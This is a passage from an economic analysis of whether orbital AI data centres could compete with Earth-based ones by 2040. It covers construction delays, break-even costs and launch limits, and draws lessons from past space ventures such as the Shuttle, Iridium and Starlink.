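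So far these measures have delayed little construction. In a project-by-project check, SemiAnalysis found that local pauses would probably delay three projects, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas. It expects 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most pauses don't cover a project's site, don't apply to the permit it needs, or don't fall at a time that would delay it. The count excludes the pause on Texas permits and any projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition.

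Ordinary delays are common, though. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, but the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that the widely repeated claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation was exaggerated.

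### When a buyer would pay half as much again

At the costs Nishball and colleagues give, a megawatt of computing on Earth costs about $11.4 million a year, including the return to investors, and earns $12 million to $13 million. If computing in orbit costs 1.5 times as much, the same megawatt there would cost $17.2 million a year. For an operator in orbit to break even, the market price of computing would have to rise by 32% to 43% and stay that high for the satellite's five-year life (author's calculations). Chip prices and rents will change by the 2030s, but the comparison holds as long as companies on Earth continue to earn only a little more than their costs.

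Some buyers might pay extra to avoid waiting. Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt. The extra cost of five years in orbit is about $29 million per megawatt. At that rate, a buyer would have to avoid roughly six to seven years of waiting to justify the extra cost (author's calculation, ignoring interest). JLL similarly says that orbit could become worth its premium if grid delays in major markets exceed five years.

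The longest queues already meet that test, but buyers can also generate power on site, for perhaps 16% more, or build in another country. Forethought notes that xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days by using its own gas turbines. Because the work BCG expects to move to orbit can run almost anywhere on Earth, a shortage in Virginia or Amsterdam wouldn't be enough to raise orbit's share. Grid connections, gas turbines and new sites would all have to be scarce in most large markets at once, and buyers would have to expect the shortage to last much longer than it takes to build and launch satellites.

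The shortage would also have to be large. If global demand for AI computing were 200 gigawatts in 2040, an eighth of it would be 25 gigawatts. Capacity on Earth would have to fall short of demand by that much, which is about eleven times the capacity that local pauses have probably delayed so far (author's calculation). Every customer left without computing on Earth would also have to pay the higher price of computing in space.

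A milder shortage seems more likely than a complete halt to building, and it could still make orbit more competitive by raising prices on Earth. If a GPU-hour on the ground cost $2.89, BCG's premium for orbit would shrink from 1.5x to 1.3x (author's calculation). But Filotico and colleagues warn that customers willing to pay extra because of delays on Earth would get a less reliable service.

Computing in orbit could also grow without a shortage on Earth. Forethought points out that SpaceX has a strategic reason to build early, even at a loss, while it has no rival in cheap heavy launches. SpaceX may already have a large customer. ABI Research reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing in orbit with SpaceX as part of an agreement in May 2026. That would be a substantial part of BCG's 18 to 27 gigawatts, though expressing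 interest doesn't commit Anthropic to buying any.

Even a severe shortage on Earth might not raise orbit's share far above BCG's range by 2040. American regulators might allow 576 Starship launches a year. At BCG's satellite mass, five years of launches at that rate would put 22 gigawatts into orbit, which is 11% of 200 gigawatts (author's calculation). A larger share would require the proposed Louisiana spaceport, lighter satellites or a large contribution from China.

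### How earlier space forecasts turned out

The Space Shuttle is the best-known failed attempt to make launches cheap. In the early 1970s NASA expected a flight to cost about $10 million, or nearly $60 million in 2011 prices, and planned for around 50 flights a year. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years and never more than nine times in one year. NASA later put the average cost of a flight at about $450 million. Including development, the programme cost about $1.5 billion per flight, some 25 times the original estimate in 2011 prices (author's calculation). The Shuttle was reusable, but preparing it to fly again took months.

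The satellite constellations of the 1990s failed for a different reason. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites for mobile phones. The network worked, but mobile networks on the ground had spread faster than Iridium's planners expected and offered smaller phones and cheaper calls. The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, nine months after it began service, and new owners bought the system for $25 million. Teledesic, which planned 840 satellites for internet access, launched one test satellite and stopped work in 2002.

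Falcon 9 shows that sceptics can be wrong too. In 2020 the head of United Launch Alliance, a rival of SpaceX, estimated that a reusable booster would have to average about ten flights to pay off. Forethought says about 15 reuses is now typical. But customers have gained less than SpaceX has. The advertised price of a launch was about $62 million in 2016, and a recent figure is $67 million.

Starlink became by far the largest satellite network ever built, but it also missed its forecast. In internal projections from 2015, which the *Wall Street Journal* later published, SpaceX expected more than 40 million subscribers by 2025. Starlink ended that year with about 9 million. Starship has been late as well. In September 2019 Musk hoped it would reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years.

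Iridium is the closest parallel to the commercial risk in BCG's forecast, because its satellites worked but customers still chose a cheaper service on the ground. Starlink had an advantage over Iridium because many of its customers live where cables and mobile networks are poor. Customers for AI work that can tolerate delays can already use data centres on the ground, so they look more like Iridium's customers in this respect.

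These cases can't give a probability for BCG's forecast. They are few, they involve different technologies and customers, and people remember them because they were spectacular. But they are a reason to distrust SpaceX's dates more than its engineering, and to ask for separate evidence that there will be customers.
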